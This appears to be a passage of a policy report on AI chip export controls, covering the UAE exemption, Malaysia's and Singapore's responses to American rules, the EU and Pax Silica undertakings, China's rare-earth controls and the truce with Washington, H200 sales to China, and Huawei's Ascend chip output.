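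Saudi Arabia did not receive the benefits that the United States gave the UAE in July 2026. It remains outside Country Group A:5, and Humain has no exemption like G42's. No public evidence suggests that Emirati export controls had improved enough since November to explain the UAE's new treatment. BIS emphasized the UAE's help against Iran, its military partnership with the United States and its investments there. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis thinks the rule will be the template if Washington grants it.

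### The argument over the rule

Critics object first that the chips could end up serving China. Warren's letter cites a Politico report that Commerce Department staff had warned of this and that the White House went ahead anyway. Besides smuggling, critics worry that Chinese companies could rent the chips remotely. Just Security argued in July that limits on such use came from the conditions in export licences, so they disappeared for any company that no longer needed a licence. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since closed much of that gap, but sellers to the exempt companies no longer have licence conditions to help them find out who is renting the chips.

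The second complaint is about money. In August, House Democrats wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that President Trump's sons co-founded (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The purchase came days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and did not become public for a year. According to press reports cited in the letter, the Trump family earned about $187 million from it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed export rules for the UAE with the family or the firm, but did not answer whether the Commerce Secretary had.

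The White House denies any conflict of interest on the grounds that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. That is a weak defence because two of those children helped to found the firm. The dates don't settle the matter. The partnership came four months after the purchase, but the Commerce Department then kept G42 waiting for another six months, and the exemption came only after the war with Iran had begun. The military explanation is enough to account for the exemption, but it doesn't rule out that the purchase also played a part.

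That explanation is a problem for the view that chips can spread controls. Just Security objects that the UAE made no new security commitments for its upgrade and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Washington granted the upgrade in return for support in a war, and the UAE would have received it even without changing its export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade by citing the military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). It added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American data centres. Defenders also make a commercial argument. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in March 2026 that letting the UAE buy American chips had been a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, *UAE's use of American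 GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, 2026). On this view, a refusal would have sent the UAE and its neighbours to Huawei.

The commercial argument is a reasonable case for selling chips, but Washington was already selling them under licence, and the argument doesn't explain why the licence requirement had to be dropped. The better defence is that BIS exempted a list of only ten companies. Eight are American, BIS can remove any company from the list, and the exemption for the Emirati companies lasts only nine months. That gives Washington some leverage in April 2027, if officials are willing to use it against a wartime partner.

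Iranian attacks may limit the results in any case. Drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war. Just Security estimates that even a six-month delay, slightly higher building costs and war insurance would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

### Emirati law and private contracts

Most of the rules that came with the chips never entered Emirati law.

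| Commitment | Form | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control system of 2007 | Emirati law | The UAE |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | G42's own decision | Nobody outside G42 |
| Security and customer checks on Microsoft's systems | Contract | Microsoft, through arbitration |
| Security and reporting terms of November 2025 | American export licence | BIS |
| Aligning security regulations; matching investment | Undertaking between governments | Neither side in court, as far as is known |
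| Named recipients of July 2026 | American regulation | BIS |

The UAE made its one clear change to national law first, in response to a threat that Washington made without giving anything up and withdrew within weeks. The later offer of chips was far more valuable but changed the behaviour of only one company, G42. This may be because American officials cared most about G42, which would own many of the chips, and could get what they wanted from it faster than through legislation. The arrangement also suited the UAE, which did not have to restrict its wider trade with China. But rules that bind G42 do not apply to other companies, so another Emirati firm could keep Chinese equipment without breaking any known Emirati rule.

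The promise to align security regulations is the part of the partnership that could still lead to changes in Emirati law. No new Emirati law on AI chips appears to have followed yet, and nothing in the partnership is as firm as the UAE's binding promise not to enrich uranium in its 2009 nuclear agreement. In their August letter, the House Democrats asked which changes in the UAE's conduct or regulations had persuaded the Commerce Department, and asked for the text of any agreement between the governments on diversion.

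None of the published terms deals with the safety of AI models. They govern who may enter a data centre, whose equipment it contains and who may rent its chips, but they do not require G42 or its customers to test a model for dangerous abilities or report its failures. Chavez hoped that such partnerships would also spread rules for responsible AI abroad, and some of their mechanisms would suit that purpose. G42 plans to build compliance checks into its computing systems, backed by cryptographic records. The logs, audits and American inspections that officials expected to require in 2025 would also have helped verify how a developer had trained a model. Since July, however, the largest buyers in the UAE have not needed the licences that were meant to include those requirements.

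## Agreements by Malaysia, the European Union and others to match American controls

Malaysia made a much more definite promise than the United Arab Emirates to align its rules with American ones. On 26 October 2025 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed a trade agreement that would oblige Malaysia to match all the export controls the United States had imposed unilaterally, in return for tariff concessions. Malaysia has not ratified the agreement, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which it was based.

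### Malaysia's permit rule for American chips

Malaysia already had an export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The government's wish for better relations with the United States probably influenced its timing. The act requires permits for exporting, transhipping or brokering arms, nuclear equipment and other goods on a government list. Section 12 is a catch-all for unlisted goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may help to make weapons of mass destruction, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains.

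On 14 July 2025 the official who runs the permit system applied section 12 to high-performance AI chips, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). Since then, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of or through Malaysia if they know or suspect that the buyer will misuse them.

American pressure is the best explanation for Malaysia's tighter export rule on American AI chips. The rule came a week after reports that Washington was considering limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). It also applies specifically to chips of American origin, whereas a government worried only about weapons would have been just as worried about equally fast chips from other countries.

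The legal basis is poorly suited to this purpose. A trader who ships servers to a Chinese company that builds chatbots may have no reason to suspect weapons work. The rule also applies only when chips cross the border, so a Chinese company can rent them in a Malaysian data centre without anyone needing a permit. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This industry-wide share is close to the 49 per cent limit on Chinese business that Nvidia's terms set for its cloud partners.

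### Article 5.2

The export-control commitments are in Article 5.2 of the *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which the White House published on the day of signing. Their strength varies considerably from one paragraph to the next.

| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| American unilateral export controls | Malaysia shall align with all those in force and ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them |
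| The Entity List and US sanctions lists | Malaysia shall cooperate, consistently with its own law, with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with listed parties |
| Foreign investment in Malaysia | Malaysia shall explore ways to review it for security risks |
| American export controls and investment reviews | The United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account |

Backfilling means selling a customer what American companies may no longer sell it. If BIS stopped an American firm from supplying parts to a Chinese chip factory, a Malaysian firm could not supply similar parts, even if they contained nothing American. Malaysia's ban, made under its own law, would go further than the American foreign direct product rule, which covers only goods made with some American input.

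The phrase "in force" could mean the controls that existed on the day of signing or whatever controls the United States had at any later time. On the second reading, American officials could change Malaysia's obligations by changing their own regulations. For example, BIS issued an Entity List rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended it within weeks. To stay aligned, Malaysia would have had to add the rule to its own regulations and then remove it, without being consulted either time. CoCom's members also accepted limits on their trade, but each could vote on the list.

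Malaysia had some protection because the duty to align applied "through its domestic regulatory process", which gave its officials control over the pace. Either side could also end the agreement with 180 days' notice.

Article 5.1 dealt with imports. If the United States restricted goods from a third country on economic or national security grounds and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. An American tariff on Chinese goods could therefore have led to a Malaysian one.

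### What Malaysia received

The main concession was on tariffs. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced in *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* that the tariff on most Malaysian goods would stay at 19 per cent, while listed products would pay none. In Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, the Malaysian economist Tham Siew Yean counts 1,711 zero-rated product categories, which made up about 12 per cent of Malaysia's exports to the United States. The exemptions therefore saved at most about $2.28 in tariffs on every $100 of those exports.

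The larger benefit to Malaysia would have been protection from further tariffs, but the agreement provided little of it, because Article 7.4 still allowed either side to impose them to protect its economic or national security. Malaysia also agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years.

The export-control terms were also uneven, since Malaysia "shall" align with American controls but the United States only "may" take its cooperation into account. The Netherlands and Japan got better terms in December 2024, when BIS gave them an exemption that let their governments decide on specific sales again.

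The agreement caused a backlash in Malaysia over its one-sided terms and the loss of sovereignty. Tengku Zafrul, the minister who had negotiated it, defended it by pointing to its termination clause. That was a fair answer on sovereignty, though Malaysia would have risked the tariffs again by leaving. His successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, called for renegotiation in December 2025, and Anwar did the same in January.

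### The Supreme Court ruling

President Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The government stopped collecting the tariffs on 24 February. White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision* concluded that the tariff ceilings and exemptions in the trade agreements would provide no benefit, because they limited a tariff that no longer existed.

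The administration replaced the lost tariffs with a 10 per cent global tariff under a different law, which allows such a tariff for only 150 days unless Congress extends it. The change damaged the bargain with Malaysia more than the lower rate alone would have. An inducement works only if states that comply do better than states that don't, and the new tariff treated both the same, so for the moment signing brought almost no advantage.

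Washington moved quickly to rebuild its leverage. On 11 March USTR opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in Malaysia and 15 other economies. The next day it opened another into forced labour, covering 60 economies. Either could lead to new tariffs on particular countries. White & Case thought USTR probably planned such investigations to keep pressure on countries to honour their agreements.

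On 16 March Johari declared the agreement "null and void", a step no other partner had taken. The next day he appeared to retreat, saying that Malaysia had not heard from the United States about any cancellation.

The description "null and void" was legally doubtful. The court had ruled on the president's power to impose tariffs. The articles on export controls did not depend on that power, so they arguably remained intact, and Tham Siew Yean points out that Washington could use the modification clause to replace the old tariffs with new ones. But the agreement was to take effect only 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia had not. In its announcement, USTR had called it a "legally binding agreement" but noted that those procedures were still to come. Article 5.2 had therefore been signed but had never become binding. The United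 States could still ask Malaysia to ratify the agreement, though Malaysia could refuse.

Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule outlasted the tariffs. Malaysia had adopted it before signing the agreement, out of concern that it could lose access to chips. The court's ruling did not affect American control over chips, because BIS bases its export controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not on the emergency law.

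### A licence requirement for five countries

Washington used that control on 16 November 2026, when BIS released a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Department said the five presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule, which is best known for its limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, followed a US scandal over contacts between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed.

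Under the rule, sellers can supply buyers headquartered in the United States without a licence but must report the transactions, as Morrison Foerster explain. Google could probably receive chips for its $15 billion project in Malaysia on those terms, while a Malaysian competitor would need a licence.

The exclusion depends on where the buyer is based, regardless of the laws of the country where the chips will be. Malaysia had introduced a permit rule for American chips sixteen months earlier, and Singapore had let American officials inspect Megaspeed's premises. Both ended up with the same requirement as Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS may look more favourably on applications from countries that cooperate, but a government could reasonably conclude that copying American controls would not keep it off the list.

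### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had a lot of investment to lose. According to Teoh, data centres accounted for 0.4 per cent of the investment the government approved in 2021 and 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts investment in data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026.

Lenders reacted before the rule existed. By 13 November banks had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres, executives told Teoh, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose group runs data centres, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days. One investment banker said that once the United States starts an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". Banks reacted in much the same way to countries on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list,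 in both cases because they expected trouble.

The government changed its position within days. On 10 November Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. Three days later the ministry said that it had not cleared any company and that customs officers were checking whether chips had left the country. By 19 November Malaysia was investigating the firm. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Johari had advised data centre operators to follow the American rules. A deputy minister also promised parliament a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

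On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, three of them in Malaysia. The Malaysian government then told the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects not to host these companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes this as both a request and an order, so its legal force is unclear. Either way, in little more than a week the threat to its chip supply had led Malaysia to do roughly what the Entity List paragraph of Article 5.2 would have required had the agreement been in force.

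Enforcing the rules will be harder, because Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their customers. On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of importers because officials could not enforce the rules without knowing who was importing the chips, as The News International reported. Washington may not have had a complete list either, since sellers had needed no American licence to ship to most Malaysian buyers before 19 November. Licence applications and the reports on American buyers should now give BIS much of the missing information, but Malaysia will see it only if American officials share it.

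Malaysia could also start licensing imports itself, but in Article 2.1 of the 2025 agreement it promised not to use import licences in a way that restricts American goods. An exception might have covered licences used to enforce export controls, but the article would still have discouraged import licensing, the simplest way to find out where the chips go.

Anwar set a limit on cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said the American condition required chips made in Malaysia by American companies to go only to the United States. As law firms describe it, the November rule contains no such requirement and instead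 covers chips going into Malaysia and data centres there. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in the negotiations, or may have misunderstood the rule.

The position was narrower than Article 5.2, which Anwar had signed thirteen months earlier. If Malaysia aligned with all American controls, a Chinese-owned factory in Malaysia could not freely send advanced AI chips to China.

On 6 December Anwar said that talks with Washington were continuing and that two ministers would ask chip manufacturers about the effects of the restrictions, since tens of thousands of workers could be affected. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) also reported that he had raised the matter with Singapore and hoped for a common position in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, which includes four of the five countries on the list. European governments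 did better against the pipeline sanctions in 1982 by resisting together, but their interests were more alike. ASEAN members not on the list could gain from data centres that avoid Malaysia.

### Singapore

Singapore has promised less than Malaysia, and its government has been more consistent. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements the multilateral export-control regimes and Security Council decisions. American chip controls are unilateral, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce such controls. It still expects companies in Singapore to take them into account.

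Police in Singapore can also use fraud law, since a buyer who lies to a supplier about who will receive a server can commit fraud even if Singaporean law allows the export. In early 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to Nvidia chips. Weeks later the government warned businesses that it did not condone using a connection with Singapore to get round other countries' controls (Export Compliance Daily, *Singapore warns companies*, 2025). The trade journal WorldECR (2025) called the level of warning unprecedented.

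This arrangement enforces American rules indirectly. American law requires suppliers to ask where the chips are going, and Singaporean law punishes buyers who give false answers. Singapore can therefore act only if a buyer lies and the police can prove it. The police investigated Megaspeed but found insufficient evidence of the suspected offences. A former executive received a warning for giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning.

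Singapore's ministers have complained that Washington gives them too little information. The minister K Shanmugam said in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, that American officials had not approached Singapore about its citizens' or companies' involvement in one American indictment. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore had asked for information on Megaspeed and that "not all of it was forthcoming".

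In 2025 Singapore's government said that Nvidia had recorded 22 per cent of its sales as going to companies in Singapore, but that only 1 per cent of the chips had physically arrived for use there. The gap easily raises suspicion, but it does not show smuggling, since companies often buy through a Singapore office and have the goods delivered elsewhere. As a result, Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips that American officials worry about.

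Since the November rule, Singapore has offered help without changing its law. It told the United States that it could arrange inspections, as it had at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). The two governments also agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. A week later, Singapore's prime minister spoke of working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

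Singapore cooperates with American inspectors without matching American controls. It can therefore tell Beijing that it applies no American law, while the inspectors get some of what they need. But this approach depends on American officials knowing where to look, and a Singaporean company that breaks an American rule without deceiving anyone may face no penalty in Singapore.

### The European Union's undertaking

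Two months before Malaysia, the European Union made a similar promise in looser language. A joint statement of 21 August 2025 set out the terms of its tariff deal with the United States, including a 15 per cent ceiling on tariffs on most European goods. The EU said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make chip exports easier once the requirements were in place.

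The statement was not a treaty, and it did not name the requirements or set a date for them. It was also unclear who could carry it out, because the European Commission negotiated it but national governments decide on export licences. The Dutch government, for example, imposed the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines. The EU added some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its common control list in late 2025, but the Commission linked these additions to commitments that member states had already made through the multilateral regimes. They are therefore weak evidence that the tariff deal changed European law.

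The American offer was also weak, because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule three months earlier and most European buyers could already import AI chips without a licence. Easier exports would have mattered only if Washington had brought back worldwide licensing.

The Supreme Court's ruling weakened the European deal less than the Malaysian one. White & Case note that the preliminary deals with the EU, Japan and South Korea also capped some tariffs imposed under a separate national security law, which the ruling did not affect. Europe therefore still had a tariff reason to keep the deal, but not necessarily to act on the deal's vaguest promise.

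### Pax Silica and the export programme

The State Department's Pax Silica initiative requires even less of its signatories. Seven countries signed its declaration on AI supply chain security in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration covers cooperation on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)).

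The declaration is not binding. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argued in *Pax Silica* that the declaration does not create or remove any agreement between governments or companies, and mainly repackages policies already under way. No signatory is known to have changed its export-control law because of it. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted exports of chipmaking machines years before. The declaration probably gained signatories quickly in part because it is not binding, so governments could sign without the kind of fight in parliament that Malaysia would have faced over Article 5.2.

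Signing Pax Silica has not so far been a reliable way to get chips, though it might still bring benefits later. Elcano expects the United States to treat signatories as allies, with priority in a crisis, and everyone else as clients who buy on American terms. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) quotes the economist Ruben Durante, who describes Singapore as the kind of "trusted node" that Washington wanted. Eleven months after Singapore signed, BIS put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The United Arab Emirates, which signed in January 2026, won its exemption mainly through its support in the war with Iran.

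The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is a more concrete offer. Groups of American companies can propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and software for foreign customers, and the government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must comply with American export controls, but the order does not require the buyer's government to adopt matching ones. A country could therefore get an American-backed data centre through the program without accepting duties like those in Article 5.2.

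## China's extraterritorial rules and its rival chips

American officials can attach conditions to AI chips because buyers have no equally good supplier. China has similar power over rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and many other products. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 per cent. In October 2025 its Commerce Ministry claimed authority over some foreign goods made with these metals, using tests much like those in the American foreign direct product rule. Chinese companies are also making their own AI chips, which gives other countries an alternative if Washington denies them American ones.

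### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

In April 2025 China responded to President Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. On 9 October it announced a much larger package of six notices, which *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) lists as numbers 55 to 58, 61 and 62. The notices extended the controls to five more rare earths, processing equipment and know-how, industrial diamonds, and materials for lithium batteries.

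Notice 61 required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence for some shipments from one foreign country to another. It covered listed goods, mainly magnets and sputtering targets (blocks of metal from which factories coat chips). A company needed a licence if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. It also needed one if it had made the goods with Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets, even if the metal came from somewhere else. Anyone reselling the controlled Chinese metals abroad needed a licence too.

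Suppose a Japanese company sells a $50 magnet to a German robot maker, and the magnet contains $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. That is 4 per cent of the price and forty times the Chinese threshold, which is 5 cents for this magnet. Under the usual American de minimis rule, the controlled content would have to exceed $12.50. If the company switched to Australian dysprosium but kept using a Chinese magnet-making process, it would still need Beijing's permission.

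| | American rules | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Home content that brings in a foreign-made good | More than 25 per cent for most destinations, any amount for some goods | 0.1 per cent or more |
| Use of home technology | Chips made with American software or machines | Listed goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered if at least half owned (Affiliates Rule, suspended) | Covered if at least half owned |
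| Chips singled out for attention | Logic at 16 nanometres or below, storage memory with 128 or more layers | Logic at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers |

The last two rows in particular suggest that Chinese officials had studied the American rules. They planned to refuse nearly all licences for foreign armed forces and for companies on China's own control lists. They would have decided case by case on materials for advanced chip production and for AI research with possible military uses. A factory in Taiwan or Arizona that makes Nvidia's chips could therefore have needed its suppliers to get Chinese approval for materials it used.

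China's claim was narrower than the American one in most respects. It covered a short list of rare-earth goods, while one version of the American rule covers almost anything a listed company might buy. Compliance would also have been hard to check, because a magnet maker would have had to trace tiny amounts of metal through several suppliers, and Chinese inspectors have no more right to search a factory in Osaka than American inspectors have to search one in Hsinchu. But a company that lied could have lost its next shipment of metal, and few refiners outside China could have replaced it.

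### The truce with Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to half-owned companies through the Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, nine days before the Chinese notices. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its new rules for a year. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks, but China's claim over foreign-made goods was not due to start until 1 December 2025, so no foreign company had to comply with it.

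The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China extended its own pause to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal. Several other Chinese measures have separate schedules.

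| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Current end date |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's six notices of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending dual-use goods to 16 American organisations | Suspended, but exporters must apply for licences | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China's extra limits on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
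| China's licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force | None |

Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) gives the terms for the 16 organisations, and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives the date for gallium and the other minerals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported friendly statements but no agreement on AI chips or export controls. Both sets of rules will come back into force unless the two leaders reach an agreement or extend the pause again by 10 January.

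The truce left the most important controls on both sides in place. The United States kept its limits on advanced chips, and China kept its licence requirements for the seven metals, including the two that matter most for magnets. American officials said after a summit in May 2026 that Beijing was issuing those licences as agreed. But Mariani reports in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a Scowcroft Group brief, that American buyers complain of deliberate delays.

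The Affiliates Rule shows that another state can push Washington into withdrawing an export control. China could do this because it had a chokepoint of its own, which Malaysia and the Emirates lack. The Chinese restrictions also hurt countries outside the dispute, since European manufacturers buy the same metals. Mariani expects the EU to keep cooperating with Washington to keep sensitive technology from China and Russia, but to become less willing to copy US controls that look like moves in an American–Chinese dispute. European governments that comply with US controls now risk Chinese retaliation over rare earths.

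### Pressure on companies that obey American rules

China has other ways to punish companies for obeying foreign law. Its Unreliable Entity List, created in 2020, lets the Commerce Ministry restrict a foreign company's trade and investment in China. The ministry added two companies in 2023, three in 2024 and 76 in 2025, by Mariani's count, and removed 15 American firms after the truce. It mainly listed American defence, drone and technology companies, many of them for selling arms to Taiwan. The clothing company PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, is a closer example of punishment for compliance. China listed it in February 2025 after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, which American law presumes to be made with forced labour.

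A Chinese regulation of 2021 works more like the orders European governments gave during the pipeline dispute. The commerce ministry can forbid companies in China to comply with a foreign law that stops them from trading with a third country. A company that loses money because another firm complied can sue that firm in a Chinese court. China has used the regulation to tell its refiners to ignore American sanctions on Iranian oil. Many of them want the cheap oil, so choosing between the two governments is easier for them than it was for Dresser's French subsidiary in 1982.

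The 2021 regulation applies poorly to chip controls because they restrict sales to China itself. A broader law from the same year allows Chinese companies to sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that discriminate against them. ASML has turned away Chinese orders for years under Dutch and American rules, yet China has kept it off the Unreliable Entity List. Chinese factories need its spare parts and engineers. Retaliation harms China least when it targets companies China can do without, but those companies rarely matter for advanced chips.

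### The sale of H200 chips to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. BIS carried this out with its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review.

Collecting the money was awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration put a 25 per cent tariff on imports instead. The law firm Pillsbury describes two narrow bands of chips that it covers:

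| Chip the band fits | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |

The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer must pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review. The duty on a chip worth $30,000 at the border would be $7,500. Pillsbury notes that importers might avoid the duty by bringing chips in temporarily for testing under a customs bond.

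Critics in Congress wanted more control over the sales. Representative John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned the Commerce Department that a global memory shortage could make it hard for sellers to meet the rule's conditions on American supply. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that a House committee passed in January would require officials to certify such sales to Congress 30 days before approving them.

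The decision also gave allies a good argument against American requests. Washington was asking the Dutch to give up sales to China for the sake of common security while it took a share of Nvidia's sales there. A fee does not make dangerous chips safer, and if the chips are not dangerous, allied companies might reasonably ask to sell goods of similar importance. American exceptions weakened CoCom in much the same way in the 1970s.

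Defenders can answer that it is consistent to sell China some older chips while asking ASML to hold back its machines. An H200 is a few years old and wears out, while a lithography machine lets China make its own chips for many years. On this view, the chip sales also keep Chinese developers working with American software. This is a reasonable argument for treating the two products differently, but it doesn't explain the payment, which makes a security control look like a source of revenue.

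Neither side has much evidence about what allies have done. No ally is known to have relaxed a control because of the H200 sales, and the Dutch have opposed the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines mainly on grounds of sovereignty. The effect is more likely to appear in the next negotiation than in existing rules.

China's reaction weakened the defenders' case. Trump repeated the offer at the May summit, but Beijing had restricted H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers. By December, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that three of China's largest technology companies were moving spending from Nvidia to domestic chips in response to American scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese business and limits on renting its chips remotely. Beijing's import restrictions push Chinese buyers in the same direction.

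### Huawei's output and performance

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia's. Nobody outside the company knows how many it makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports a few months later said it planned to make about 600,000 of one model, the 910C, in 2026. Actual output may differ from that plan, and Huawei has since moved on to newer chips.

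The best recent clue to Huawei's output is an order from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is most of what Kessler thought Huawei could make in all of 2025. Demand is still well ahead of supply. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce, and Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admits it cannot keep up. American controls are part of the reason, since Huawei cannot buy the best chipmaking tools or the newest memory from South Korea and the United States. It now designs its own memory but has released few production figures.

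The 950DT is also much slower than Nvidia's best chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) estimates that an order of 2,008 Ascend chips, some of them possibly an older model, would match a few hundred of Nvidia's top processors in training. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, four to seven Ascend chips do the work of one top Nvidia chip. DeepSeek's 160,000 would then equal roughly 24,000 to 40,000 top Nvidia chips, about the size of the single licence for 35,000 that G42 received in November 2025. The comparison is crude because it depends on the task and on which Nvidia chip is counted.

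Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its SuperPod design will soon link up to 100,000 chips, The Straits Times reports. Huawei also plans to double computing power with each generation, with the Ascend 960 due in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. According to Peddie, the training version of the 960 will arrive three quarters earlier than originally planned. The gap with Nvidia will close only if Nvidia's chips improve more slowly than Huawei's. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running them.

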